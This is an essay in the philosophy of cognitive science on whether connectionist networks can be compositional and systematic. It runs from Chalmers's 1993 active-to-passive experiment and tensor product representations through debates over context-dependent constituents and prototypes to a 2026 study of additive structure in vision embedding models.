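In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), the philosopher David Chalmers describes an experiment meant to show that a network can process encoded sentences without first decoding them. He used active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John". Five options each for subject, verb and object gave 125 sentences of each kind. Each word had its own pattern over 13 units. A memory of Pollack's type, with 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units, took three 13-unit patterns at a time. It encoded each of the 250 sentences as 13 numbers and could decode all of them.

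Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive counterpart. It learned from 75 randomly chosen pairs. For the other 50 active sentences, the memory decoded the second network's output to the correct passive sentence every time. Training from passive to active also gave 100 per cent accuracy. A table of the 75 memorised pairs would have done no better than chance on the remaining 50 sentences.

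This is much better evidence than Pollack's four test cases, but it has limits. The memory had already learned to encode all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. Training used 75 of the 125 sentences, so every word had almost certainly occurred in every position it could take. Chalmers grants that people can learn the passive without seeing more than half of the possible sentences, and he presents the experiment as showing what a finished network can do, not as a model of learning. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that common feedforward and recurrent networks, as researchers then used them, could not show strong systematicity, which requires a learner to handle sentences that are new in more demanding ways.

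Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, recounts McLaughlin's other complaints that the network ignored details of English, such as the change in the verb's ending, and that it owed its success to training on pairs. Hadley thinks the first complaint sets a stricter standard than Fodor and Pylyshyn did, since they had asked only about rearranging and separating parts. Hadley replies to the second that evolution could have wired in the weights that training produced here.

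Chalmers concludes that the network is in no sense an implementation of a Classical algorithm, because a Classical process would have to extract the constituents first. By design, the second network never ran the memory's decoder, but its 13 hidden units could still have represented the subject and object separately in some other form. The 1993 paper reports the network's accuracy but doesn't analyse what those units encoded.

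Tensor products give a cleaner counterexample, because every step is open to view. With the overlapping roles (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) turns each role into the other. Multiplying the representation of John's loving Mary by it gives

| John loves Mary | role-swapping matrix | result |
|---|---|---|
| (2.8, 2.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (3.6, 0.8) |
| (2.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | (2.2, 1.6) |

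and the result is exactly the sum of Mary⊗agent and John⊗patient. Neither (1, 2) nor (3, 1) appears at any stage. Since the matrix changes only the roles, it works for any fillers, including a name the network has never used before. It is one general rule, which applies without unpacking and is not a list of associations, so Lormand's two options are not the only ones. But swapping two roles is a simple operation. Lormand's rule about containers has to match the X in a desire with the X in a belief, and this example doesn't show that a network could do that without decoding either of them.

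### What does the causing

In Smolensky's account, the same mental representation is a pattern of activity at a lower level of analysis and a symbolic structure at a higher one. The laws that govern the units produce the behaviour, and the fillers and roles explain why it is so orderly. Smolensky did not claim that John's vector causes anything. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky likens connectionist explanations to those of the physical sciences. A physicist may likewise explain a ball's path by splitting the force on it into horizontal and vertical components, although only one force acts.

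For a linear layer with weights W, the idea is easy to make precise:

W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂) = W(f₁⊗r₁) + W(f₂⊗r₂).

Under a linear map, the effect of the whole vector is exactly the sum of the effects its bindings would have separately. The bindings therefore help explain the effect, but the same equation holds for any other way of splitting the vector in two, so it can't be what makes John and Mary the parts. If a nonlinear function follows, the effects are generally no longer additive.

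Hadley defends a stronger claim, that the constituents have causal power. Hadley argues that the vectors for "cat" and "sees" cause the complex pattern to have certain mathematical regularities, and that these regularities cause systematic behaviour, so the vectors are also causes of that behaviour. But by this reasoning, too many things would count as constituents. If a clerk filed every sentence under a random number, the words would cause the number and the number would cause whatever the clerk did next, yet nothing after the filing would respond to any particular word. The argument therefore has to depend on the regularities that later processes use, and these are properties of the complex pattern itself.

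Hadley's comparison with Classical systems is more persuasive. A symbol on a tape has its effect only after an algorithm has analysed the string to find the symbol and its relation to the others. Even a physically present part therefore has causal power only if something is set up to respond to it. Some on the Classical side still disagreed, including Tetzlaff (2006), who held in *Bee-ing There* that constituents which are not tokened cannot explain systematicity, and concluded that honeybees, whose navigation appears to be systematic, probably have a kind of language of thought.

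Guarini uses the difference between levels to argue that Smolensky's networks do not implement a Classical system. On Guarini's definition, a lower-level account implements a higher-level one only if the higher-level account is a complete and precise algorithm for what the system does. A Pascal program is such an algorithm, so machine code implements it. In a nonlinear network with distributed representations, only the account of the individual units is complete, and a description in terms of fillers and roles is approximate.

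Fodor and McLaughlin answered that lower-level descriptions are often more precise, and that chemistry would still be a legitimate science even if quantum mechanics could not fully replace it. Guarini agrees, but thinks this misses the difference between Classical systems and Smolensky's. If a network's hardware is flawless, a Classical program completely describes what happens when the network runs it, but a description of one of Smolensky's nonlinear systems in terms of representations is still incomplete.

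This part of the defence works only for networks in which the symbolic description is approximate. In the role-swapping example, "exchange the agent and the patient" describes the change exactly, so by Guarini's definition the network may well implement a symbol system that has this exchange as a basic operation. For linear cases like this one, the appeal to levels is not enough, and Guarini has to rely on the other part of the defence, that a Classical system must token its constituents and a tensor product network need not.

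### Whether a network has to be systematic

Fodor and McLaughlin raise a further objection, which would stand even if all these networks worked. They think it is a law of nature that anyone who can think aRb can think bRa, so connectionists have to explain "how systematicity could be necessary". They allow that Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa, but say he could equally replace bRa with the unrelated zSq, or *The Last of the Mohicans*. A Classical system, they say, does not leave its designer this choice, because any such system that can token aRb already has a, R and b.

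But a system that has the three symbols may still be unable to put them in another order. Some process has to build bRa, and Hadley points out that the Classical explanation takes suitable processes for granted. Smolensky charged more strongly that Classical theorists get systematicity "by assuming it". Hadley finds this unfair, since the general kind of algorithm they have in mind is easy to guess, but thinks connectionists may take processes for granted to the same extent. Aizawa's Turing machine, which can represent only one of the two thoughts, poses the same problem for the claim of necessity. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a symbol system needs an extra restriction to block a permutation. This reply seems to help tensor product networks just as much, because a network that can multiply any filler by any role and add the results also needs something extra to stop it from representing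 bRa.

Guarini argues that "connectionist" covers almost any non-Classical system that runs on many units in parallel, so being connectionist doesn't guarantee systematicity. The tensor product architecture does guarantee it, given the fillers, the roles and the operations. Fodor and McLaughlin compare a particular kind of symbol system with networks in general, and the result would look different if they compared a particular kind of network with all machines that handle symbols.

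Chalmers replies that they should ask whether the same creature would still be systematic if it had grown up in different circumstances, not whether it would be systematic with different wiring. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody takes this to show that human systematicity is an accident. An explanation therefore needs a property that makes a network systematic and an account of why development reliably produces networks with that property. In 1993, Chalmers thought connectionists had the property but not the account. In a present-day language model, training takes the place of development, and the roles the model learns can depend on the training data.

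I think this demand for an account of development is all that remains of the objection, though even the law it rests on is in some doubt.

Hadley cites evidence that children do not show strong forms of systematicity when they first learn language, and that they seem to progress in stages to handling increasingly novel sentences. If systematicity develops this way, a theory that made it strictly necessary would predict more of it than children show at first.

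### Whether "mere implementation" is a defeat

Niklasson and van Gelder report in *On being systematically connectionist* that, by 1994, no major defender of the Classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. One reason is that defenders could always call a clearly successful network an implementation of a Classical architecture.

Chalmers thinks a network could implement a Classical account of compositional thought and still offer something new about the rest of the mind. He imagines two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, who argue that because conditioning is a fact, the first cognitive psychologists must either ignore it and have a defective theory, or accept it and admit that they are only implementing behaviourism. Their mistake is to treat conditioning as the whole of the mind. Compositionality is also only part of the mind, and seems to matter less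 for perception, categorisation or the control of movement.

Classicists can fairly answer that the argument was about thought, and that if a network reasons only by running a symbol system, the symbol system explains the reasoning. Chalmers's reply defends connectionism as a theory of the mind in general, but does not answer that point.

There is also a dispute about what would count as an implementation. Aydede argues that the language of thought hypothesis requires structured representations and processes that respond to their structure, but does not specify how a physical system provides them. If so, a successful tensor product network would be a new kind of language of thought. Lormand similarly distinguishes whether a network implements some language of thought from whether it implements one already described. A network could do the first without the second, in which case both sides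 would be partly right.

Lormand nevertheless worries that too loose a definition of a syntactic part would make the language of thought hypothesis trivial. He uses an example from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a drinks machine takes four kinds of coin. Round coins produce coffee and square ones tea, while red coins add milk and blue ones don't. The machine is systematic because the mechanisms that handle round red and square blue coins also handle round blue and square red ones. If being red counts as a part of the coin, almost anything systematic has syntactic parts, and the language of thought no longer explains systematicity. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more permissive about such cases, and treats the shape, colours and arrow of a no-left-turn sign as analogues of simple expressions.

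Lormand requires that parts occupy different places or times, as words do. Sounds can fail this requirement. If an oboe stood for John and a trumpet for Mary, the two sounds could fill the same room at once. Lormand doubted that patterns of activation could combine like this, but when the roles are fully distributed, every unit carries some of every binding, and the bindings overlap much as the sounds do. Under their definitions, Lormand would call a network that computed directly on such sums of bindings a counterexample to the language of thought, and Aydede would call it an instance, even if they agreed on everything the network does.

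### Whether later processing acts on the part

The definitions leave open whether the processes that come after a representation respond to its parts, which is a question of fact about each network. Decoding can't determine this, and neither can the method McCoy (2025) describes, which tests trained networks for tensor products by fitting one to their vectors.

An intervention can test better than decoding whether a network uses a part. Suppose we add (Bill − John)⊗agent to the network's state for "John loves Mary". If later processing acts on the agent, the network should now produce "Mary is loved by Bill" and identify Bill as the lover, with Mary still the one who is loved. The same change should have the same effect when the patient is Sally, while a random change of equal size should not. In an exact tensor product, however, the altered vector is the vector for "Bill loves Mary", so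 a network that had memorised its responses to that sentence would also pass. The test therefore has to include combinations that were absent from training, for which the network could not have memorised responses.

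## How much a part may change with its context

Replacing John with Bill by adding (Bill − John)⊗agent assumes that the same vector stands for John in every thought about him. In 1988, Smolensky doubted that a realistic network would have such a vector even for coffee. The example grew out of a debate at the 1984 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, where Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee.

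Smolensky imagined a network and subtracted its pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup with coffee. In the cup with coffee, the active units stand for features such as an upright container with a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt odour, a brown liquid with a flat top and curved sides, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. The subtraction removes only the container with its handle. The remaining pattern represents coffee as it is in a cup, because it still includes the liquid's curved sides and its contact with porcelain. Pylyshyn could equally have started with a can, a tree or a man with coffee, and each would have left a different pattern.

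Smolensky concluded that the pattern for a cup with coffee divides only approximately into a coffee part and a cup part, since features like the brown liquid touching porcelain belong to the two together. The coffee part also depends on its context, which changes the features that make up the pattern, whereas the context of a written word is just the other words around it. The coffee patterns from different contexts still have what Smolensky called a family resemblance. Later processing responds to what they have in common, so their approximate equivalence can work nearly as well as the exact sameness of a repeated word.

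Lormand argues that the coffee network has syntactically structured representations after all. This is plausible for the network as Smolensky describes it, because most of the units that represent the coffee don't also represent the cup. But his argument doesn't settle whether the coffee in the cup and the coffee in the can are represented by the same constituent.

### Idioms, chickens and good books

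Fodor and Pylyshyn suspected that people overestimate how much a word's meaning varies, because they mistake other things for variation. Idioms are not compositional, because someone who knows the words "kicked" and "bucket" can't work out from them that the man who kicked the bucket has died. But idioms are not systematic either, since "the man kicked over the bucket" has nothing to do with death. Some linguists have since argued that many idioms do have meaningful parts. In "spill the beans", for example, "spill" can mean reveal and "beans" can mean secrets.

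"Chicken" seems to mean an animal in "feed the chicken" and a food in "chicken to eat". If "feed the" could make a word for a food mean an animal, then "feed the pork" should mean feeding a pig, and it doesn't. Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that "chicken" already has two meanings and that the context only selects one. Their test shows that "feed the" doesn't create the animal meaning, but it doesn't show where the food meaning comes from. "Lamb", "rabbit" and "duck" can also name either an animal or its meat. This suggests a general rule that lets the word for an animal also name its meat, with exceptions where English has a separate word for the meat, such as "pork".

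Fodor and Pylyshyn think "good" has the same meaning in "good book" and "good rest", even though a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed. They take it to mean roughly "answers to the relevant interest in things of this kind", where the noun determines which interest is relevant. This explains why a person can know that a good flurg answers to the relevant interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is.

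Explaining a shift in meaning by ambiguity requires a separate entry for each meaning, so a theory that explained every shift this way would need a very long list. The explanation of "good" requires only one entry for all nouns, including new ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that connectionists must choose between "kick the bucket" and "brown cow" as the model of how words combine, but their own account of "good" is a third option, in which a single rule determines how the word's contribution to a phrase depends on the noun.

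They have a stronger argument against replacing sameness with family resemblance. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" stands for the same transitive relation throughout. If it stood for two similar relations instead, such as covering less ground in a day in one premise and having a lower top speed in the other, the conclusion would not follow on either reading. It is not enough for both relations to be transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, it does not follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

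### Vehicle, content and effect

The argument about turtles requires the same content in each premise, but not the same vehicle. Someone could write one premise by hand and type the other, and the inference would be just as valid. In a tensor product network with orthogonal roles, the patterns for John-as-agent and John-as-patient don't overlap, yet both represent John. So a difference between the patterns for coffee isn't enough to show that they differ in meaning.

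Content can also change while the vehicle stays the same. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about "chicken", the word stands for a bird in one sentence and for meat in another. A network that used one pattern for both meanings would have a stable vehicle, but later processing would have to determine the intended meaning from the rest of the sentence.

Effects can vary even when vehicle and content are both fixed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Fodor that uses examples like the thought that it is raining. During a dry spell, this thought may lead to the thought that the garden needs the rain, while on a mountain hike it may lead to the thought of turning back. Fodor took such cases to show that much of thinking is not computation as the language of thought hypothesis describes it, since computation responds only to syntax, and the syntax is the same in both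 cases. A simple reply to this example is that the thinker has other premises in each case, one about the garden and one about the hike. Fodor's deeper worry was that any belief could turn out to be relevant. Even so, a constituent can't be expected to have the same effects whatever accompanies it, but it should make the same contribution when the accompanying states are the same. A process that only checks for rain should get the same answer in the garden and on the mountain.

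Classicists also have trouble saying when two symbols are the same. The encyclopedia lists three possible criteria: meaning, physical type and role in computation. Susan Schneider has argued that none of them is adequate as it stands. Meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain in physical terms. Physical types are unlikely to match from one brain to another, and no two people's symbols have exactly the same role. The last two problems are less serious when both occurrences are in a single trained network.

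Fodor and McLaughlin demanded that constituents be identical from one context to the next. Physical identity is too strict a requirement even for a digital computer, in which the voltage that stands for a 1 varies slightly. The variation does no harm because every later component treats all voltages within a certain range alike. In the coffee patterns, however, the difference between coffee in a cup and coffee in a can carries information that some later process may depend on.

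Content is harder to identify in a network than vehicle or effect. Smolensky holds that an internal state represents its surroundings correctly to the extent that the system meets its goals, for instance by predicting what happens next. He adds that a failure can't generally be traced to one state or part of a state. This makes it hard to say what the coffee part represents by itself, or when it would be wrong.

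### When the more similar pattern is the wrong one

A smaller version of the example shows how the effects of a pattern can stay the same although the pattern changes. Let five units stand for hot, brown, burnt smell, touches porcelain and touches tin. Coffee in a cup is then (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and coffee in a can, assuming it is cold, is (0, 1, 1, 0, 1). A common measure of similarity between vectors is the cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. Here it is

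2 / (2 × √3) ≈ 0.58.

Suppose a later unit has to detect coffee. One readout adds up the units for brown and burnt smell and responds if the total is at least 2. Another uses the pattern for the coffee in the cup as its weights, so it adds up the first four units and responds if the total is at least 3.

| | pattern | brown + burnt smell (needs 2) | copied from the cup (needs 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
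| coffee in a cup | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| coffee in a can | (0, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| tea in a cup | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| coffee on a tree | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The readout based on brown color and burnt smell detects coffee in both the cup and the can, and doesn't respond to tea. The readout copied from the cup responds to tea but fails to detect coffee in the can. Coffee is therefore the same constituent in both containers for some readouts at most.

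The tea also shows why similarity is a poor test of whether two patterns are the same constituent. Its cosine with the coffee in the cup is about 0.87, compared with 0.58 for the coffee in the can. Any similarity threshold low enough to include the canned coffee would therefore also include the tea.

Neither readout detects coffee on a tree, since the berries are neither brown nor hot and have no burnt smell. It shares none of these five features with the other coffees. A person knows that the drink comes from the berries, so a network with that knowledge would need another feature to connect the two.

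Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, found a related limit on what similar patterns can explain. From "John painted the chair red", people infer that the chair is red, and they do the same with green or blue. A network can generalise like this if it has already learned similar patterns for the colours, because examples with red then train the same weights that blue will use. But people can also answer correctly when John paints the chair mango. If the network has learned "mango" only as a fruit, the word's pattern may lie on different units, whose connections haven't been trained for this task. English speakers can even answer when the colour is "aka", without knowing that it is Japanese for red. Phillips concludes that a network needs a way to represent relations independently of the related items, which models based on tensor products have.

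### Item, context and interaction

A change of context can have a regular effect on everything in it or a different effect on each thing. To separate these, let v(i, c) be the pattern for item i in context c, after subtracting the empty container as Pylyshyn suggested. It can be written as

v(i, c) = a(i) + b(c) + d(i, c).

Here a(i) is what the item contributes in every context, b(c) is the context's effect on any item in it, and d(i, c) is an interaction term for whatever the other two leave out.

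In the five-feature example, coffee can contribute (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), for brown and burnt smell. A cup adds (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), since drinks in cups are hot and touch porcelain, and a can adds (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The sums are exactly the two coffee patterns, so the interaction is zero. A readout can ignore what the container adds, as the one on brown and burnt smell does. A process that knows what the container is can also subtract its contribution:

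(1, 1, 1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0)

(0, 1, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0).

The same coffee vector comes out both times, even though the patterns that went in had a cosine of only 0.58.

The division into a and b is partly arbitrary, because moving a constant vector from one to the other leaves every sum unchanged. There is a way to check for an interaction that avoids this problem. If tea in a can is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), then

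v(coffee, cup) − v(coffee, can) = (1, 0, 0, 1, −1)

v(tea, cup) − v(tea, can) = (1, 0, 0, 1, −1).

Moving from the can to the cup changes both drinks in the same way. If the two changes differed, at least one pairing of container and drink would have an interaction, no matter how we divided up the rest.

An interaction need not be a problem. The tensor product John⊗agent is generally not the sum of a John part and an agent part, so by this formula it may consist largely of interaction. But the same rule produces the product for every filler, and the agent's dual vector recovers John from it exactly. Smolensky's "brown liquid touching porcelain" may also follow a general rule. A unit that multiplied brown by porcelain would be active for coffee and tea in a porcelain cup but not for milk, without anyone specifying its activity for each drink.

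The effect of a context is lawful if the same operation turns every item's own vector into the pattern that occurs in that context. A reader that has the context available can undo the operation as long as no two items produce the same pattern. If growing on a tree removes the brown colour and the burnt smell from every item, the effect is lawful, but coffee and cocoa both become (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and no reader could tell them apart.

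If each pair of item and context has its own interaction and no rule connects these interactions, the system has to learn every pair separately, like the entries in the phrase book from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Nothing it learned from coffee in a cup, coffee in a can and tea in a cup would help it with tea in a can. With 1,000 items and 100 contexts, a system without interactions needs 1,100 vectors, and a system with an unrelated interaction for every pair needs another 100,000.

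The standard principle of compositionality doesn't rule out such a system. The philosopher Zoltán Gendler Szabó explains that the principle tacitly excludes any influence on the meaning of a whole other than the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. A table with 100,000 unrelated entries meets this condition because it gives one result for each pair. An explanation of systematicity also needs what a system learns about one pair to apply to the next, and the principle doesn't require this.

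Real systems can contain both regular effects and exceptions. English speakers have to memorise "kick the bucket", but they still understand "kick the ball". For a readout with weights w, an interaction d changes the score by w·d. If w·d is zero, d can be arbitrarily large without affecting that readout, but otherwise even a small d can matter if the score is close to the threshold. How much a part may vary therefore depends on which later processes use it, and can't be determined from a single similarity figure such as 0.58.

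### Concepts that change with their use

Some psychologists have thought that human concepts vary with context far more than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed. For example, thinking of an apple as food brings different properties to mind than thinking of it as something to throw. *Direct Inferences in a Connectionist Knowledge Structure* (Hollbach, 1989) proposed a model of human cognition in which all the properties of a concept depend on context. Each concept has several facets, each corresponding to a different function of the thing.

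There is some evidence for a default. Eleanor Rosch found in 1975 that seeing the word "bird" helps people identify a picture of a robin faster, but doesn't help with atypical birds. A natural explanation is that "bird" by itself partly activates typical examples. In 1980, Anderson and Shifrin took the extreme position that the meaning of "bird" depends entirely on its context and that readers represent the word by a particular example, which would probably be a chicken in "The bird walked across the barnyard".

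Examples like these show that what people imagine varies, but the extreme position claims more than that. Readers who learn that Tommy lugged a truck up a hill imagine a heavier toy than the one Billy picked up, and a much lighter truck than one Superman would lug. But "lug" roughly means to carry something that is heavy for the person carrying it. Readers can work out the truck's weight from that meaning and a guess about Tommy's strength, without changing their concept of a truck. The same may be true of the facets of an apple. They have to be stored somewhere before a context can select one, and that store could be the same on every occasion.

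In 1982 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou distinguished context-independent from context-dependent information in concepts, which seems a better starting point than either extreme. People probably think of roundness whenever they read the word "basketball", but they think of its ability to float mainly in contexts where that matters, such as when someone has fallen into the water.

The philosopher Andy Clark saw sensitivity to context as one of the main attractions of connectionism. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes Clark's most extreme example, a network that Jeffrey Elman built to predict the next word in a sequence. The network's extra units carried context from the preceding words, and each occurrence of a word had its own internal pattern.

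The network could still have reusable representations of words even if a word's pattern is different each time it occurs. If the pattern for "coffee" is always the same vector plus one determined by the preceding words, the patterns will all differ but share a common part. The important question is whether the patterns differ in a lawful way, and counting them can't answer it. Stich complains more generally that Clark never explains what makes a pattern represent one thing and not another, or when a network would be misrepresenting something. Without such an explanation, nobody can say whether two of Elman's patterns differ in content or only in their vehicle.

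### Prototypes and pet fish

The dispute about context is sharpest over prototypes. A prototype represents what is typical of a category or especially informative about it. The one for apples might include the colour red, a round shape and a sweet taste, each weighted by its importance. Prototypes explain why people judge a sparrow to be a more typical bird than a penguin, and why they are quicker to recognise that a cow is a mammal than that a beluga whale is. They also closely resemble the patterns of features in Smolensky's example. But it is hard to explain how prototypes combine. Pet fish typically live in tanks, but living in a tank is arguably not typical of pets or of fish.

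Del Pinal, in *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, gives two conditions that a compositional theory of prototypes would have to meet. When two expressions combine, the features of the result may come only from the prototypes of those two expressions, and the procedure that combines them must be the same for all phrases of the same type. The second condition excludes the phrase book, which Szabó's principle alone does not exclude.

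A model from 1988 by Edward Smith and colleagues meets both conditions. To combine "purple" with "apple", it finds the dimension that "purple" belongs to, colour, then replaces red with purple and gives colour more weight. Everything else about the apple stays the same. The same steps work for a purple ball or a red apple, so this is a lawful effect of context in the sense above.

People don't always combine concepts this way. Participants in some early experiments thought Harvard-educated carpenters were typically idealistic, although they didn't think this of carpenters or of Harvard-educated people in general. Del Pinal suggests that most people would imagine a neon-green carrot as inedible or even poisonous, not just oddly coloured. The colour alone doesn't explain this, since neon-green sweets can be edible.

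The best evidence comes from an experiment by Johnson and Keil in 2000, because it used phrases participants were unlikely to have seen before. One group listed features of combinations such as "arctic bicycle" and "hospital bicycle", and another listed features of the separate words. Most features ranked as typical of the new combinations were not typical of either word. For example, participants listed spiked tyres for an arctic bicycle, and meters and dials for a hospital bicycle.

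In the formula above, the spiked tyres of an arctic bicycle belong to the interaction. Participants presumably had no stored meaning for the phrase, so they can't have recalled the tyres from it. They probably reasoned that the Arctic is icy and that ordinary tyres slip on ice. An interaction that is new to the thinker can therefore come from general knowledge rather than from a fixed operation on two prototypes, and general knowledge also applies to other unfamiliar phrases. The choice between a lawful effect and a list of exceptions is thus less stark than the example of cups and cans suggests.

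### Whether the shift belongs to the meaning

Prototype theorists such as James Hampton and Jesse Prinz respond by giving up strict compositionality. On their view, what people believe about the world normally helps determine what a phrase means, and people can still understand indefinitely many phrases. Del Pinal reports that most linguists and philosophers think this gives up too much.

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same examples. They argue that prototypes are not meanings, because meanings combine and prototypes don't. They use compositionality in a similar way against theories on which the meaning of a word is its use, a set of criteria for applying it, or an ability to recognise what it applies to. They think this leaves only two theories, that all word meanings are primitive or that some are primitive and definitions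 supply the rest. On this view, "pet fish" applies to whatever is both a pet and a fish. Someone could understand the phrase without knowing that such fish live in tanks, which is a fact about the fish rather than part of the phrase's meaning.

The argument needs more than compositionality. Paul Horwich had claimed that compositionality places no constraint on what word meanings are. Fodor and Lepore concede that he is right, strictly speaking, and that compositionality reduces the options to two only when combined with other requirements on a theory of meaning. A prototype theorist can therefore resist the argument by rejecting one of those other requirements.

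Del Pinal tries to keep both prototypes and strict compositionality. On his account, context may influence which of the information stored with a word enters working memory, but the words then combine without further help from context or general beliefs. Prototypes include what a thing is for and where it comes from, as well as its appearance and statistics, which makes it easier to see how "bicycle" could contribute something about tyres and grip. However, the words must already contain what the phrase will need, and adding more general knowledge to them to ensure this brings the proposal closer to the view of Hampton and Prinz.

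Suppose a network's pattern for "bicycle" gains a feature for spiked tyres whenever "arctic" comes before it. Fodor and Lepore could say that the meaning of "bicycle" stays the same and the network has added a belief about arctic bicycles, while Hampton and Prinz could say that the meaning has changed. The activations would be the same either way. But both sides would expect the network to still treat an arctic bicycle as a bicycle, which an experiment can test.

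## How far trained networks' representations split into reusable parts

In the example of cups and cans, moving a drink from one container to the other changed every drink's pattern in the same way. A trained network need not be this regular. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) examines networks that turn an image into a vector, and what those vectors must be like for simple classifiers to recognise familiar properties in combinations that were not in their training data. Under the paper's conditions, each vector must be a sum of parts, one for each property, with no interaction term.

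### What perfect generalisation would require

Uselis and colleagues describe an image by k concepts, such as shape and colour, each with n possible values. The nᵏ combinations make up the concept space. A network with fixed weights turns each image into a vector, and for each concept a linear readout scores every value from that vector and selects the highest-scoring one. With CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the vector for a caption such as "a photo of a cat" can serve as the readout weights for detecting cats.

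A rule then determines which sets of combinations count as valid for training the readouts, and Uselis and colleagues make three demands:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some vector exists that the readouts would classify as that combination.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any valid set classify every combination correctly, including those outside the set.
- Stability: readouts trained on different valid sets give the same probabilities for any input.

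The theorem applies to concepts with two values each and to readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. It covers two rules for valid training sets. The first allows any set with one more than half of all combinations, which guarantees that both values of every concept occur. The second allows any set made up of an anchor combination and k others that each differ from it in a single concept.

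With only shape and colour, both rules allow any three of the four combinations. Suppose the network represents a red square as (0, 0), a red circle as (2, 0), a blue square as (0, 1) and a blue circle as (2, 1). When a straight boundary can separate the examples, gradient descent tends towards the one with the widest margin. Here the widest-margin boundary between squares and circles is x = 1, whichever three images the readout learns from.

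If the blue circle moves to (3, 1), going from square to circle adds (2, 0) for red shapes and (3, 0) for blue ones, so the vectors are no longer sums of a shape part and a colour part. A shape readout trained without the blue circle still has its boundary at x = 1, but one trained without the red square has it at 2x − y = 1.5. Both readouts classify all four images correctly, but the red square is 1 unit from the first boundary and about 0.67 from the second, so the readouts classify it with different confidence and stability fails.

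Even if a representation is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, a readout can still fail on a new combination when the parts are not at right angles. Suppose the blue square is at (1, 1) and the blue circle at (3, 1), while the red square stays at (0, 0) and the red circle at (2, 0). Going from square to circle now adds (2, 0) for both colours, and going from red to blue adds (1, 1) for both shapes. But a shape readout trained without the red circle has its boundary at x = 2, which passes through the red circle, so the readout cannot classify it.

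The general proof starts from an anchor and its k neighbours. Only one neighbour differs from the anchor in shape. Because it is the only example of its shape, it must lie exactly on the margin. Any combination can be that single example if the anchor is chosen suitably, and stability ensures that the shape readout is the same for every such choice. The shape readout therefore gives every circle one score and every square the opposite score, whatever their other properties. Uselis and colleagues then show that switching the shape always moves the vector by the same amount along the readout's weights. Switching the colour doesn't change the shape score, so it must move the vector at right angles to those weights.

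Conversely, vectors built from orthogonal parts satisfy all three demands in the same setting. But correct classification alone doesn't guarantee this structure. Uselis and colleagues construct vectors that linear readouts classify perfectly, even though sums of parts explain as little as 32 per cent of the vectors' variance. The theorem therefore depends mostly on stability, which they describe as an idealisation.

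They also prove that k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. For example, a linear readout can pick out each of ten positions that lie along one line. A stricter readout that had to give every match the same score and every mismatch the same lower score would need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, where n is the number of values per concept. For six concepts with ten values each, this raises the minimum from 6 to 55. The image networks they tested use vectors with at least 384 dimensions, which is more than enough for a handful of concepts.

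### How close image networks come

Uselis and colleagues measured how far existing networks have this structure. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The images came from datasets that vary a few properties systematically. One of these was a version of dSprites with 180,000 images of simple figures that differ in shape, size, colour, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

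To estimate the part for "square", they averaged the vectors of all the images that contain a square. They then added up the estimated parts for each image and calculated R², the share of the variance in the vectors that these sums explain. Before calculating R², they kept only the directions that the readouts use and rescaled them so that none could dominate. In an artificial two-dimensional example, vectors that carried no information about one of two concepts scored 0.991 without rescaling and 0.564 with it.

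The trained networks scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Sums of parts therefore explain roughly half of the rescaled variance in the trained networks. As the artificial example suggests, such a score can occur when some directions are almost perfectly additive and others are not additive at all, or when all of them are partly additive.

Orthogonality is also partial. Uselis and colleagues measured the absolute cosine between the directions in which the vectors move as concepts change. It averaged about 0.1 between directions for different concepts in the trained networks and 0.32 in an untrained one. Directions for the same concept were much more alike, at about 0.54.

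Networks with a higher R² were also more accurate on new combinations. In the main experiment, Uselis and colleagues trained the readouts on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on others. The correlation persisted when they trained on anywhere from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of the combinations, though it flattened where accuracy was already close to perfect. A network can apparently do well on new combinations without meeting the theorem's exact conditions.

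The correlation fits the theory, but both numbers depend on the same readouts, and a network that is better in general might score higher on each. An experiment testing whether making a network's vectors more additive improves its accuracy would be stronger evidence, but the study didn't include one.

The part of the representations that the sums don't explain is spread over many directions, and Uselis and colleagues conclude from this that it has no structure. But separate exceptions for each combination of animal and background could also be spread over many directions, so the measurement rules out a few strong interactions better than it rules out many small ones.

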